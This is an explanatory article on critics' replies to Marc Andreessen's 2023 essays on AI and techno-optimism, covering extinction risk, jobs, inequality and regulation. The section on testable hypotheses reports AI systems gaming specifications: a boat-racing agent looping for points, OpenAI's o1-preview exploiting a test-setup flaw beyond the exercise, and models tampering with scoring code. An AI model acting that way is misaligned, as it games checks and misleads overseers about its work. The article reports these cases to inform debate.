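# Critics' replies to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

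## What did Andreessen claim in the two essays?

In 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published two long essays praising artificial intelligence and technology in general. AI safety writers, journalists, economists and ethicists wrote replies, many of them hostile, and some fellow optimists agreed with him fully or partly.

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and later co-founded the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). AI is core to many of the startups he invests in, Guzman noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023). Critics pointed out that Andreessen stood to profit from the hands-off policy he recommended.

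Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on the a16z website on 6 June. He said in a podcast interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, a remark reported in Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed on 16 October. It is shorter, at 5,221 words by the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), but covers a much wider range of subjects.

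### The June essay: the case for AI and the motives of its critics

"Why AI Will Save the World" begins by defining AI as the use of mathematics and software to teach computers to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge in ways similar to how people do it. Andreessen says AI is a computer program like any other, and that people own and control it as they do any other technology. He says it is not "killer software and robots that will spring to life" and decide to murder everyone.

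Andreessen's positive case for AI is that it will add to human intelligence, and so should improve whatever intelligence improves. He writes that smarter people do better at almost everything, from school and income to health, parenting and life satisfaction. He also credits intelligence with building the modern world and raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He expects AI to bring an infinitely patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and political leader, faster growth and a golden age in the arts. He also expects wars to kill fewer people, because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions under pressure. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation".

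Andreessen attributes the widespread fear of AI to moral panic, a social contagion that he thinks has accompanied every important technology from electric light to the internet. He grants that new technologies have often had bad outcomes and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. But he argues that panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly, and that various people are now using the panic to demand new laws.

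He sorts those people into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", labels he takes from economists. During Prohibition in the 1920s, devout Christians campaigned against alcohol because they believed it was destroying society, while bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. The Baptists of AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. Andreessen writes, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from startups and from open source software, which anyone may use and modify. He adds that anyone paid a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too.

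Andreessen argues that the bootleggers win. His example is the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but he says the big banks captured it and are now much larger than before. So he concludes that even sincere campaigners who are right end up giving cover to a cartel. His firm, a16z, has continued to use the argument. *The Precautionary Empire* credits it to the June essay and gives it as a reason for the firm's own political programme.

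Andreessen then says that impugning motives is not enough, and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He takes up five.

### The five risks

**AI will kill us all.** Extinction risk from AI, often called existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Many who worry about it have in mind misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In 2023, most of the major figures in the field signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling for the world to treat the risk as a priority, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

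Andreessen thinks the whole idea is a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He gives his reasons in a few sentences, leaving the first premise partly implicit. Set out in steps, they are:

1. Drives, such as the will to survive or to defeat a rival, come from evolution. Animals and people have them because billions of years of natural selection primed them for the fight.
2. AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code running on computers, which people build, own, use and control.
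3. Therefore AI wants nothing. It has no goals, and so it cannot have the goal of killing anyone.

He also gives a shorter version of the argument, based on being alive rather than having evolved. He says AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Critics immediately disputed this inference, including the venture firm Point Nine in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*.

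Andreessen also objects to the fear of extinction on scientific grounds. He writes that some of the people who hold it want to ban AI development, and that some would go as far as airstrikes on data centres and risking nuclear war. He thinks such demands need evidence. "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" he asks in "Why AI Will Save the World", and how would anyone know that a danger zone was near? He says the usual reply is only that he can't prove extinction won't happen.

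Andreessen then returns to motives, which he says he would not normally discuss, and offers three explanations for the believers in AI risk. First, some of them build AI themselves, and he says they express dramatic guilt to claim importance for their work, an idea he takes from John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. Second, others are professional safety experts and ethicists, whom he describes as "paid to be doomers". Third, he says AI risk "has developed into a cult" that has drawn in industry experts and rich donors as well as fringe characters. He compares it to millenarian movements, which expect a catastrophe to sweep away the present order and a purified world to follow. He says such extreme beliefs should not decide the future of laws and society.

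**AI will ruin our society.** This fear is about hate speech and misinformation, and Andreessen discusses it under "AI alignment". He says people who think AI will kill everyone use the term "AI safety", while people who worry about social harm now use "alignment". Researchers more commonly use "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the goals its designers intend, whatever kind of harm is at issue.

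Andreessen asks whose values AI should be aligned with. He compares this to the dispute over "trust and safety", the work technology companies do to limit abuse and harm on their products. He concedes that no platform can allow everything, since every country outlaws some content and nearly everyone agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists will keep demanding that it cover more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He expects the same fight over AI to matter far more, because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He believes a small American elite should not decide what AI may say.

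Andreessen argues that people who fear AI will take all our jobs commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do leaves less for people. In his account, a new technology lets businesses produce more with less, which lowers prices. Customers spend the savings on other things, and this new demand creates industries that hire the people whom machines replaced. He argues that wages rise too, because workers with better tools add more to output, and if one employer won't pay them for the extra productivity, a competitor will.

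As evidence, Andreessen points to two recent scares about job losses, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. He says that by late 2019, just before Covid, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

He also considers the reply that this time is different because AI could replace all human labour. In that case, he argues, productivity would grow at an unprecedented rate and the prices of existing goods would drop to almost nothing. Consumers would be vastly better off, and entrepreneurs would rush to employ as many people and as much AI as they could to meet consumers' new wants. If AI took over those jobs too, the cycle would repeat, leading to "a material utopia" that he says we would be lucky to reach.

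Andreessen treats the fear that AI will cause crippling inequality as Marx's old claim that the owners of the machines will end up with everything. He answers that owners get richest by selling to as many people as possible. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and used the money to build cheaper cars, which made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. AI was already going the same way in June 2023, when anyone could use the chatbots in Microsoft Bing and Google Bard for free. He argues that customers capture most of the value of a new technology. He accepts that inequality is a real problem, but blames it on housing, education and health care, the sectors where he thinks government does most to keep new technology out.

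**Bad people will use AI to do bad things.** This is the one claim Andreessen agrees with. He says there is "no question" that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he denies that a ban could help. He argues that plutonium is hard to get, whereas AI is made of mathematics and code, and anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers online. Stopping that, in his view, would take a world government watching every computer.

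Andreessen's own remedy for the misuse of AI is to rely on the law and to use AI for defence. He says that existing law already covers hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons, and that he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is still legal. If somebody finds one, he says, governments can ban it. He also argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands make it useful to the people whose job is to stop attacks, so governments and companies should use it for cyberdefence and biological defence. Against fake videos, he suggests cryptographic signatures, which would let people prove that they are real and that their recordings are genuine.

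### China, and what to do

Andreessen adds a danger outside his numbered list that he calls probably the scariest of all, which is that the Chinese Communist Party is also developing AI. He says the party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread its version abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he writes, and the West does not.

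The policy he draws from all this, which Andreessen sets out as a five-point plan, is to go faster:

- Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, without winning rules that shield them from competition.
- Startups should have the same freedom, with neither government help nor government-protected rivals in their way.
- Open source AI should face no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
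- Governments should work with the private sector to use AI for defence against misuse, and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- Companies, scientists and governments should together drive Western AI to global dominance, eventually inside China itself.

The slogan for the last point is Ronald Reagan's on the Cold War: "We win, they lose."

### The manifesto

Four months later, Andreessen extended his claim from AI to technology as a whole. The manifesto is more a creed than an argument with opponents, written as a long series of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe". It advocates techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it will solve most problems. Andreessen goes further, claiming that there is no material problem, whether caused by nature or by technology, "that cannot be solved with more technology".

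Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources have physical and political limits, so only technology can drive growth forever.

Andreessen wants markets to steer technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among the people closest to each purchase, where no central planner can collect it. Prices carry that knowledge, and entrepreneurs learn from high prices where to build. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and thinks it will endlessly produce cheaper goods and new wants. He says this machine works for people, and he sees no conflict between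 profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, since the profits pay for it. But he opposes a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

The manifesto also strengthens two of the June arguments. On jobs, Andreessen adds David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best in the world at everything will buy most things from others, because making them would take time away from more valuable work. He concludes that a properly free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. On inequality, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it generates. Because the other 98% goes to the rest of society, Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic".

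Andreessen wants everyone to reach the energy consumption of rich countries and then to multiply it by 1,000, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. He thinks the planet could easily hold 50 billion people. Even so, he denies being a utopian, and says that change comes only at the margin and that people should test ideas empirically.

Andreessen believes AI can prevent many common causes of death, among them car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and, in the best-known sentence, that letting people die because somebody prevented a life-saving AI from existing "is a form of murder". The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* narrows this a little by mentioning only regulation. His word is "deceleration", which would also cover a company's decision to hold back.

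Near the end comes a section headed "The Enemy", which drew more criticism in the press than anything else in the manifesto. Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and against life, and lists the names under which he thinks people have waged it:

- "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle"
- "trust and safety" and "tech ethics"
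- "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies) and the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals"
- "social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism"
- "de-growth" and "the limits of growth"

Andreessen also lists stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" of the universities among his enemies. He singles out the Precautionary Principle, the rule that society should hold back a technology while serious doubts about its safety remain. He says that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.

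He opens the section, though, by saying, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He says the people who hold those ideas are captured by them and suffering from resentment, and he invites them to change sides.

The manifesto ends with a reading list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" instead of footnotes. Many are free-market economists, such as Adam Smith, Hayek and Milton Friedman. The list also includes Nietzsche, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Another entry is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the 1909 *Manifesto of Futurism*. Andreessen rewrites part of Marinetti's manifesto in one passage, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

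The first two names on the list, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, are anonymous Twitter accounts belonging to leaders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Members of this movement want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible, and call their opponents "decels". Andreessen uses the word "accelerationism" in the manifesto but never names the movement, though 404 Media noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle.

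## What did critics say against his dismissal of extinction risk?

Several of the critics who answered Andreessen on extinction risk liked much of the rest of what he wrote, but objected to his reasons for ruling out a catastrophe. Christoph Janz of Point Nine, a firm that invests in AI startups, agreed completely with his list of benefits. The private equity investor who wrote *Why AI may not save the world* hopes AI will let people live almost indefinitely, but still found Andreessen's grasp of the risks basic.

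### Does an AI have to be alive to be dangerous?

Andreessen's main argument was that AI has no goals, because it did not evolve and is not alive. Janz answered with a well-known thought experiment in which somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Without safeguards, the AI might turn all available matter into paperclips, including the Earth and the people on it. It would need no hatred or survival instinct to do this, because it would be following a harmless-sounding instruction to an extreme.

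This reply depends on what "goal" means. In everyday speech, to have a goal is to want something, and perhaps only living things can want. AI researchers often use the word in a weaker sense, in which a system has a goal if it chooses actions that bring about some outcome and changes them when circumstances change. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense without being alive. The paperclip story requires only this weaker sense. So even if Andreessen is right that AI will never come alive, he could be wrong that it can't pursue an outcome that kills people.

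Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, argued in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023) that harm can happen without anyone wanting it. He gave the example of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, whose builders did not want a meltdown. His other example, a pandemic escaping from a laboratory in Wuhan, is weaker because nobody has established that this happened. Patel added that AI could become more powerful than any human.

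Andreessen's own claims make that last point hard for him to deny, because a technology that could do what he expects of AI could also do a great deal of damage. He said in an interview that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented, though Fortune (2023) also reported his view that it is "just" a technical development that responds to prompts. He expects AI to advise generals and to become the control layer for everything in the world.

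One of Patel's readers questioned the premise about evolution. Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next word better. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, logic and some problem solving, and the reader suggested that it could learn goals in the same way. This is a problem for Andreessen's argument because he credits natural selection, which is also a blind process of adjustment, with giving animals their drives. But the comparison only shows that training might produce drives. Animals that didn't try to survive left fewer descendants, whereas training a model to predict text doesn't directly reward survival.

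Another reader pointed out that people can own and control a machine without controlling what follows from its existence. A president with a nuclear button can't stop an enemy from using theirs. Similarly, each bank could control its own AI trading system, and each army its own autonomous weapons, and together they could still cause a disaster that nobody chose, even if the AI had no goals.

Some of Patel's readers defended Andreessen. They said he had promised tools to augment human intelligence, not superhuman minds, and that imagining a dangerous program doesn't show that anybody can build one. One compared regulating AI on these grounds to regulating lasers in case somebody makes one that eats through the Earth's core. This argument is different from Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, and better.

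On this view, dangerous AI is merely far off or unlikely, rather than a category error. Whether that is true depends on what AI will be able to do and how soon, and Andreessen gave no forecast that would rule out the danger.

Patel, whom Andreessen blocked on Twitter, agreed with him that people overstate the danger of AI misinformation, that regulation often backfires, and that it matters whether China gets ahead. But he thought a Chinese lead would be harmful in large part because Chinese developers would probably give no thought to alignment. If so, Andreessen's most urgent reason for going faster depends partly on the problem he dismisses. A reader objected that the Chinese government has more reason than anyone to work on alignment, because it won't tolerate an AI that departs from its political agenda. The objection is fair as far as censorship goes, but getting a chatbot to follow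 the party line is probably much easier than keeping a very capable system under control.

### Motives and cults

Janz also complained that Andreessen psychoanalysed the people who worry about AI instead of answering them. People can believe something true for bad reasons. Even if everyone who feared extinction belonged to a cult or was paid to be afraid, we would still need to work out whether AI could kill us.

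Janz overstated his case a little when he wrote that Andreessen's sentence about AI not being alive was the only thing he said about the issue itself. Andreessen had also argued from evolution and asked for a testable hypothesis. Motives also matter more than Janz allowed. He listed Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking as great minds who had described how things could go wrong. Most readers can't check the reasoning of such people and have to decide whether to trust them, so it is sensible to ask what they stand to gain.

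Andreessen's three explanations don't cover that list very well. Hawking was a physicist who neither built AI nor made a career in AI safety, so only the cult explanation could apply to him. But Andreessen gave no way to tell a cult member from someone who found the arguments convincing. His explanation could therefore be applied to any believer, which makes it no more testable than the doctrine he was attacking.

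Some critics questioned Andreessen's motives in turn. One of Patel's readers, who said they disliked ad hominem arguments, suspected that the essay was a "shill for his investments". Andreessen does have money at stake, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they could still be sound.

### Does technology's good record make AI safe?

Both of Andreessen's essays rely on an argument from history that people feared earlier technologies, and those technologies made life better. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He accepts that technological progress has almost certainly done more than anything else to improve human life, but argues that it is a fallacy to infer that every individual advance is good. Before the manifesto appeared, Yglesias had abandoned several drafts on the subject because he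 doubted that anyone really believed this.

His simplest counterexample is fentanyl. Over about ten years, manufacturers and dealers became much more productive at making and distributing the drug, and the result was terrible. He adds crack, cigarettes and slot machines. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a great advance for Europeans and a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas.

Nuclear power is a harder case for Yglesias because he agrees with Andreessen about it. He thinks activists in the 1970s exaggerated the dangers and won rules so burdensome that nuclear plants became uneconomical, which led to dirtier air and more carbon emissions. But he thinks some regulation was still needed, though less than the activists won, because it would be very bad to flush nuclear waste down the toilet and no shop should sell nuclear weapons.

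Yglesias then asks how people would feel if aliens with advanced technology were arriving tomorrow. Most would be both excited and scared, and they could not tell from the general record of technology which feeling was right. He says he isn't qualified to judge whether AI companies can build the superintelligent systems they talk about, but he denies that anyone can dismiss the risk by pointing out that technology is usually good. Yglesias (2026) returned to the theme in *Technological progress isn't always good*, writing that the Luddites were wrong but that their error is not a universal law.

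The historical argument is also less reliable when applied to extinction, because if a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. Humanity's survival of every technology so far is some evidence that it will survive the next one, but it is weak evidence about a machine that differs from all the earlier ones in the relevant way.

A reader of Yglesias defended Andreessen by arguing that techno-optimists believe activists and officials are bad at deciding which progress to allow, not that all progress is good. This fits Andreessen's warning in June about regulatory capture. Yglesias also overstated his case in calling Andreessen opposed to any kind of regulation, since Andreessen accepts existing criminal law and would let governments ban new misuses as people find them. But the defence is about who should decide, and it gives no reason to think AI is safe. A policy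 of fixing problems after they appear would also fail if the first one caused human extinction.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) that technology has brought enormous benefits, but he treated AI as a special case because it could overtake human intelligence and displace us. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, ahead of those that help attackers. Nielsen observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that this position doesn't reduce to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". Andreessen, who also wants AI for defence, could reply that the same AI usually serves both attack and defence, which would make it hard to speed up one ahead of the other.

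### The dial of progress

Yglesias suspected that some techno-optimists only say they believe that new technology is never worth worrying about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, had already proposed a reason why they might. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023) he considered Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he thinks highly intelligent and well-meaning, and asked why their arguments about AI risk were so poor. His theory is that they reason as follows:

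1. Public debate can't handle nuance. In practice a society has a single dial, which sets how freely people may build and do things in every field, from housing and energy to AI.
2. If the dial goes up, civilisation prospers. If it goes down far enough, civilisation perishes.
3. The ideal policy would be to turn the dial up almost everywhere and make a narrow exception to prevent extinction. But this is too subtle for politics to deliver.
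4. Warnings about AI therefore just turn the dial down. They do harm in every other field, and even within AI the new rules favour insiders and miss the real danger.
5. So the right thing to do is to praise progress by whatever means work. It hardly matters whether each argument is accurate.

Mowshowitz's evidence is mainly an analogy with Covid, when public debate was reduced to whether to do more or less against the virus. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed infecting small groups of volunteers in isolation. Cowen replied that in practice this would become a policy of letting the disease spread unchecked, because only very blunt messages get through to the public. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen had a point, but notes that people gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors. He credits the people who kept insisting on the details.

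Mowshowitz would turn the dial of progress all the way up, even at some risk from AI, because he thinks a richer and calmer society would make better decisions about AI too. But he rejects the fifth step, because preventing extinction would take carefully designed measures, and nobody can design them if both sides use arguments as weapons. He proposes that people worried about AI campaign harder for housing, energy and science, and that in exchange the optimists discuss extinction honestly or decline to discuss it. He also suggests putting as much effort into making AI safe as into making it more capable, an idea he takes from Hinton.

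A reader of Zvi's newsletter offered a simpler explanation. Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were doing "normal motivated reasoning", having settled on their conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail. The manifesto's list of enemies fits either explanation, since it groups "existential risk" with sustainability and trust and safety as if they were all one thing. But the reader's explanation doesn't require Andreessen to be using arguments he knows are bad. It also fits better with the June essay, where he readily admits that AI will help criminals and terrorists, a point he might have left out if he were choosing his arguments strategically.

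Neither explanation shows whether AI is dangerous. Mowshowitz complains about Bulverism, which is explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that it is false. His own theory comes close to Bulverism, though he is much kinder to Andreessen than Andreessen was to the "doomers".

Hanson endorses progress at full speed, and his position doesn't depend on denying that AI will have goals. He expects machines very different from us to replace biological humans, but he regards them as our descendants. When Mowshowitz called this extinction, Hanson objected that we don't call our ancestors of a million years ago extinct just because we have changed. Andreessen can't use this argument, because he promises that people will continue to own and control AI.

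### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen's strongest challenge was to ask what would falsify the fear of extinction, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether AI will kill everyone. If people take every reassuring result to mean only that the danger has not arrived yet, no evidence could refute the fear.

Mowshowitz accused the optimists of "isolated demands for rigor", or asking for proof only from the other side. Andreessen's forecast of a material utopia is no easier to test in advance than a forecast of extinction. He therefore applies his standard unevenly, but pointing this out doesn't supply the testable hypothesis he asked for.

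A better answer is to break the fear into steps and test those that can be tested. One step is that AI systems will pursue a task in ways their makers did not intend, and there was evidence of this well before Andreessen wrote. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system outscored human players without finishing the race, by circling endlessly in one spot and hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Researchers at DeepMind later published a collection of similar cases, which they called specification gaming.

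Language models have done something similar in tests of their hacking skills. In 2024 OpenAI asked its o1-preview model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a mistake in OpenAI's test setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the text from there without solving the exercise as intended.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that some of the most advanced models had also cheated on tests by exploiting faults in the scoring code. One model, asked to make a program run faster, instead tampered with how the program's speed was measured.

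These cases are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't have goals in any sense that matters. OpenAI's o1-preview did more than answer a prompt. It worked through several steps towards an end and went outside the exercise its developers had designed. That behaviour was real even if, as Andreessen might say, "goal" is only a figure of speech when applied to software.

The cases do not establish that AI will cause extinction. People had set all of these tasks, and the systems reached high scores or right answers by the wrong method, without hurting anyone or escaping human control. The researchers also noticed what had happened. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to be able to overpower humanity, pursue a goal incompatible with our survival, and defeat every attempt to stop it, and none of these cases shows any of those things.

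Andreessen could therefore treat them as ordinary engineering failures, in which developers made mistakes, discovered them and can correct them, as happened with aircraft and power stations. His critics would reply that this works only while people can notice the failures and survive them. The disagreement can be tested, at least in part. Andreessen's view would gain support if AI systems followed their makers' intentions more reliably as they became more capable, and his critics' view would gain support if the systems departed from those intentions more often or hid it better. Either trend would begin to answer his question about the danger zone.

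## What did journalists, economists and ethicists object to?

Most of the people who attacked Andreessen in newspapers and magazines cared less about extinction than about who would get the money and power in the future he described. Gideon Lichfield, then the editor of Wired, answered the June essay within two days, but the manifesto drew far more replies.

Some of the replies were mostly mockery. Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called Andreessen "a kind of capitalist Che Guevara", and Elizabeth Spiers, writing in The New York Times, thought the manifesto less coherent than the Unabomber's. Several of the critics who mocked Andreessen also made arguments, though.

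### Who gets the benefits?

In June Andreessen had argued that workers with better tools produce more, and that employers then compete for them by raising pay. Lichfield's reply on jobs drew on *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who think higher productivity often fails to raise pay. An employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more worker would add, and automation can raise average output per worker without raising that amount.

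Acemoglu and Johnson use an old joke to illustrate why higher productivity need not raise wages. The factory of the future has two employees, a man who feeds the dog and a dog that keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker would be enormous, but the owner would have no reason to hire anyone else. They argue that wages rise when technology also creates new tasks for people, and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

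This argument doesn't depend on there being a fixed amount of work, so Andreessen's charge that his opponents commit the lump of labour fallacy doesn't apply to it. People who lose their jobs to machines may all find new ones and still earn less than before.

Economists disagree about whether governments can steer technology towards better results. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gave the book a quite negative review. The political scientist Henry Farrell defended it in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), and Smith was still arguing with him two years later in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*. Steering is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance which inventions will create good jobs. That is also a problem for Andreessen, who is confident that the new jobs will pay well.

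James Pethokoukis, the manifesto's best-known defender on economics, had published a book in praise of technology-driven growth two weeks before the manifesto appeared. Ropek had quoted, as an example of bad libertarian economics, Andreessen's claim that productivity growth is the main driver of economic growth, wages and new jobs. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, Pethokoukis replied that every introductory economics course teaches this. If a country keeps adding machines or workers without any new technology, each addition produces less than the one before, so in the long run only better technology can keep living standards rising.

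Pethokoukis is right about that sentence. But he then says that growth brings higher incomes for everyone, and the economists he quotes, Paul Krugman and Gregory Mankiw, don't say that. They were writing about the living standards of a whole country, which can rise while some people in it get poorer. Similarly, Andreessen cites Nordhaus's figure that 98% of the value of an innovation goes to the rest of society, but that figure doesn't show how the value is divided among people.

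Dave Karpf, a professor who studies the history of predictions about the digital future, thought there was already evidence against Andreessen's promises. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, he pointed out that writers at Wired had made the same promises in the 1990s, saying that if governments left markets alone, everyone would prosper and technology would take care of the environment. Thirty years later, the United States had its largest wealth gap since the 1920s, and the climate was in serious trouble.

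Karpf's argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks inequality will solve itself, but it leaves out that extreme poverty worldwide fell by more than half over the same period, which is the sort of progress Andreessen has in mind. Karpf also blames the wealth gap largely on tax policy, which a country could change without slowing technology down.

### Who creates new technology?

Andreessen counts "statism" among his enemies, but several critics replied that governments had paid for much of the technology he admires. In his New York Times column *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen* (2023), Ezra Klein agreed that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power, but found it curious that Andreessen ignored solar, wind and batteries, where public policy had produced stunning advances. Karpf added that public money built Silicon Valley during the space race, and that Tesla would not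 exist without California's emissions trading scheme. Andreessen had used Tesla in June as a model of how markets spread technology. His own career began at a federally funded computing centre at a public university, where he helped write Mosaic.

Smith liked the manifesto much more than Klein or Karpf did, and endorsed it as the kind of enthusiasm people needed after the gloomy 2010s. But his *Thoughts on techno-optimism* makes the best economic argument for a large government role. Most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who did nothing to produce it, including competitors who copy it and later inventors who build on it. Andreessen takes this to show that innovation is philanthropic. Smith replies that philanthropy is never enough to solve most social problems, and that for the same reason a market left to itself will do too little research. His examples of the government's role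 are the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project, the Covid vaccines and the internet, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA helped create.

Smith would also take bureaucracies and monopolies off the list of enemies. He complains that American environmental law lets private citizens delay building projects in court for years, even when the projects break no rules. He wants competent officials who can check a project and approve it quickly, which requires better bureaucracy, not just less of it. On monopolies, he cites Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and Google, which did much of the early work on generative AI. Both companies were profitable enough to afford research that mostly benefited others.

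Pethokoukis also accepts a big role for government in basic research, although he wrote in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. The two positions are compatible if "statism" means governments running the economy, not paying for science. Andreessen had himself asked governments in June to work with companies on AI for defence and medicine. He could accept most of this history, but he would have to give up the idea that markets and technology are enough by themselves.

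Karpf's deeper complaint was that Andreessen treats technology as something that only speeds up or slows down, when people also choose its direction. AI will develop differently depending on whether the biggest profits are in weapons or laboratory science, and on whether government agencies have to check systems for bias before using them. Some choices would both speed up AI development and make AI safer, such as subsidising chip factories while protecting patients' privacy.

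Smith agrees with much of this. He distinguishes passive optimists, who think technology will improve life whatever we do, from active optimists, who think it will only if we choose the right policies. He calls himself mostly active. Karpf replies that he agrees with the active version too, despite not being a techno-optimist, and that Smith is really a pragmatist like him.

Karpf's test case was Cruise, a driverless car company that California had just ordered off the roads. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian and driven another 20 feet, and Karpf said the company then lied to regulators about it. He expected Smith to want consequences for the company and Andreessen to blame the regulators for the delay. That is a guess about Andreessen, but it follows from his claim that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths. Smith's endorsement supports Andreessen less than it first appears to, because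 Smith treats good policy as a condition of progress, while the manifesto treats policy mainly as an obstacle.

### Andreessen's own interests

Critics made a more specific conflict-of-interest charge in October than in June. Karpf noted that a16z had spent three years promoting cryptocurrency ventures, including Axie Infinity and the company behind the Bored Ape Yacht Club, and that many small investors had lost their savings in crypto. He thought this was why people wanted more regulation of the firm's investments. Andreessen instead blamed a campaign of demoralisation for turning the public against technology.

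This objection is better than pointing out that Andreessen is rich, because it offers a competing explanation of the distrust he complains about. It doesn't explain everything in the manifesto, though. Roberts (2023), who edits Fortune's crypto coverage, pointed out that the manifesto never mentions crypto, which would be odd if it were an advertisement for Andreessen's investments.

In June, Andreessen counted almost anyone paid to worry about AI as a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor who campaigns against rules on his own investments is also a bootlegger, so Andreessen is in a poor position to object to the charge.

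### Ethics and safety as enemies

Axios thought most of the manifesto made a strong case but that the list of enemies spoiled it. Andreessen listed "tech ethics" as an enemy, though his own firm has a written code of ethics. He also listed "trust and safety" while sitting on the board of Meta, which employs many people to do that work.

Hypocrisy doesn't make a view false, but the inconsistency suggests that Andreessen didn't mean the list literally. Axios suggested, more charitably, that he put the terms in quotation marks because he thinks they are good ideas that people have taken too far. But he never says how far is too far, so a founder could quote the manifesto to justify either skipping a safety review or just cutting pointless paperwork.

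Axios also responded to the list by citing the collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder was then on trial for fraud, as an example of what happens when a company ignores risk management. It is not a very good example, because Andreessen's firm hadn't invested in FTX and fraud is already a crime under laws he accepts.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who has founded two AI companies, wrote in reply, "I am a techno-optimist, too." Jones (2023) quoted him at length in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*. Marcus argued that long-term optimism about technology means working on its risks so that the benefits arrive, and not treating the people who notice those risks as enemies. Jones observed that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made points similar to Andreessen's a day later and caused much less outcry. Altman also doubted that universal basic income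 was enough, and thought developers could only learn what was safe by releasing products to the public. Tone explains part of the difference, but Jones thought Andreessen's optimism also left no room for doubt.

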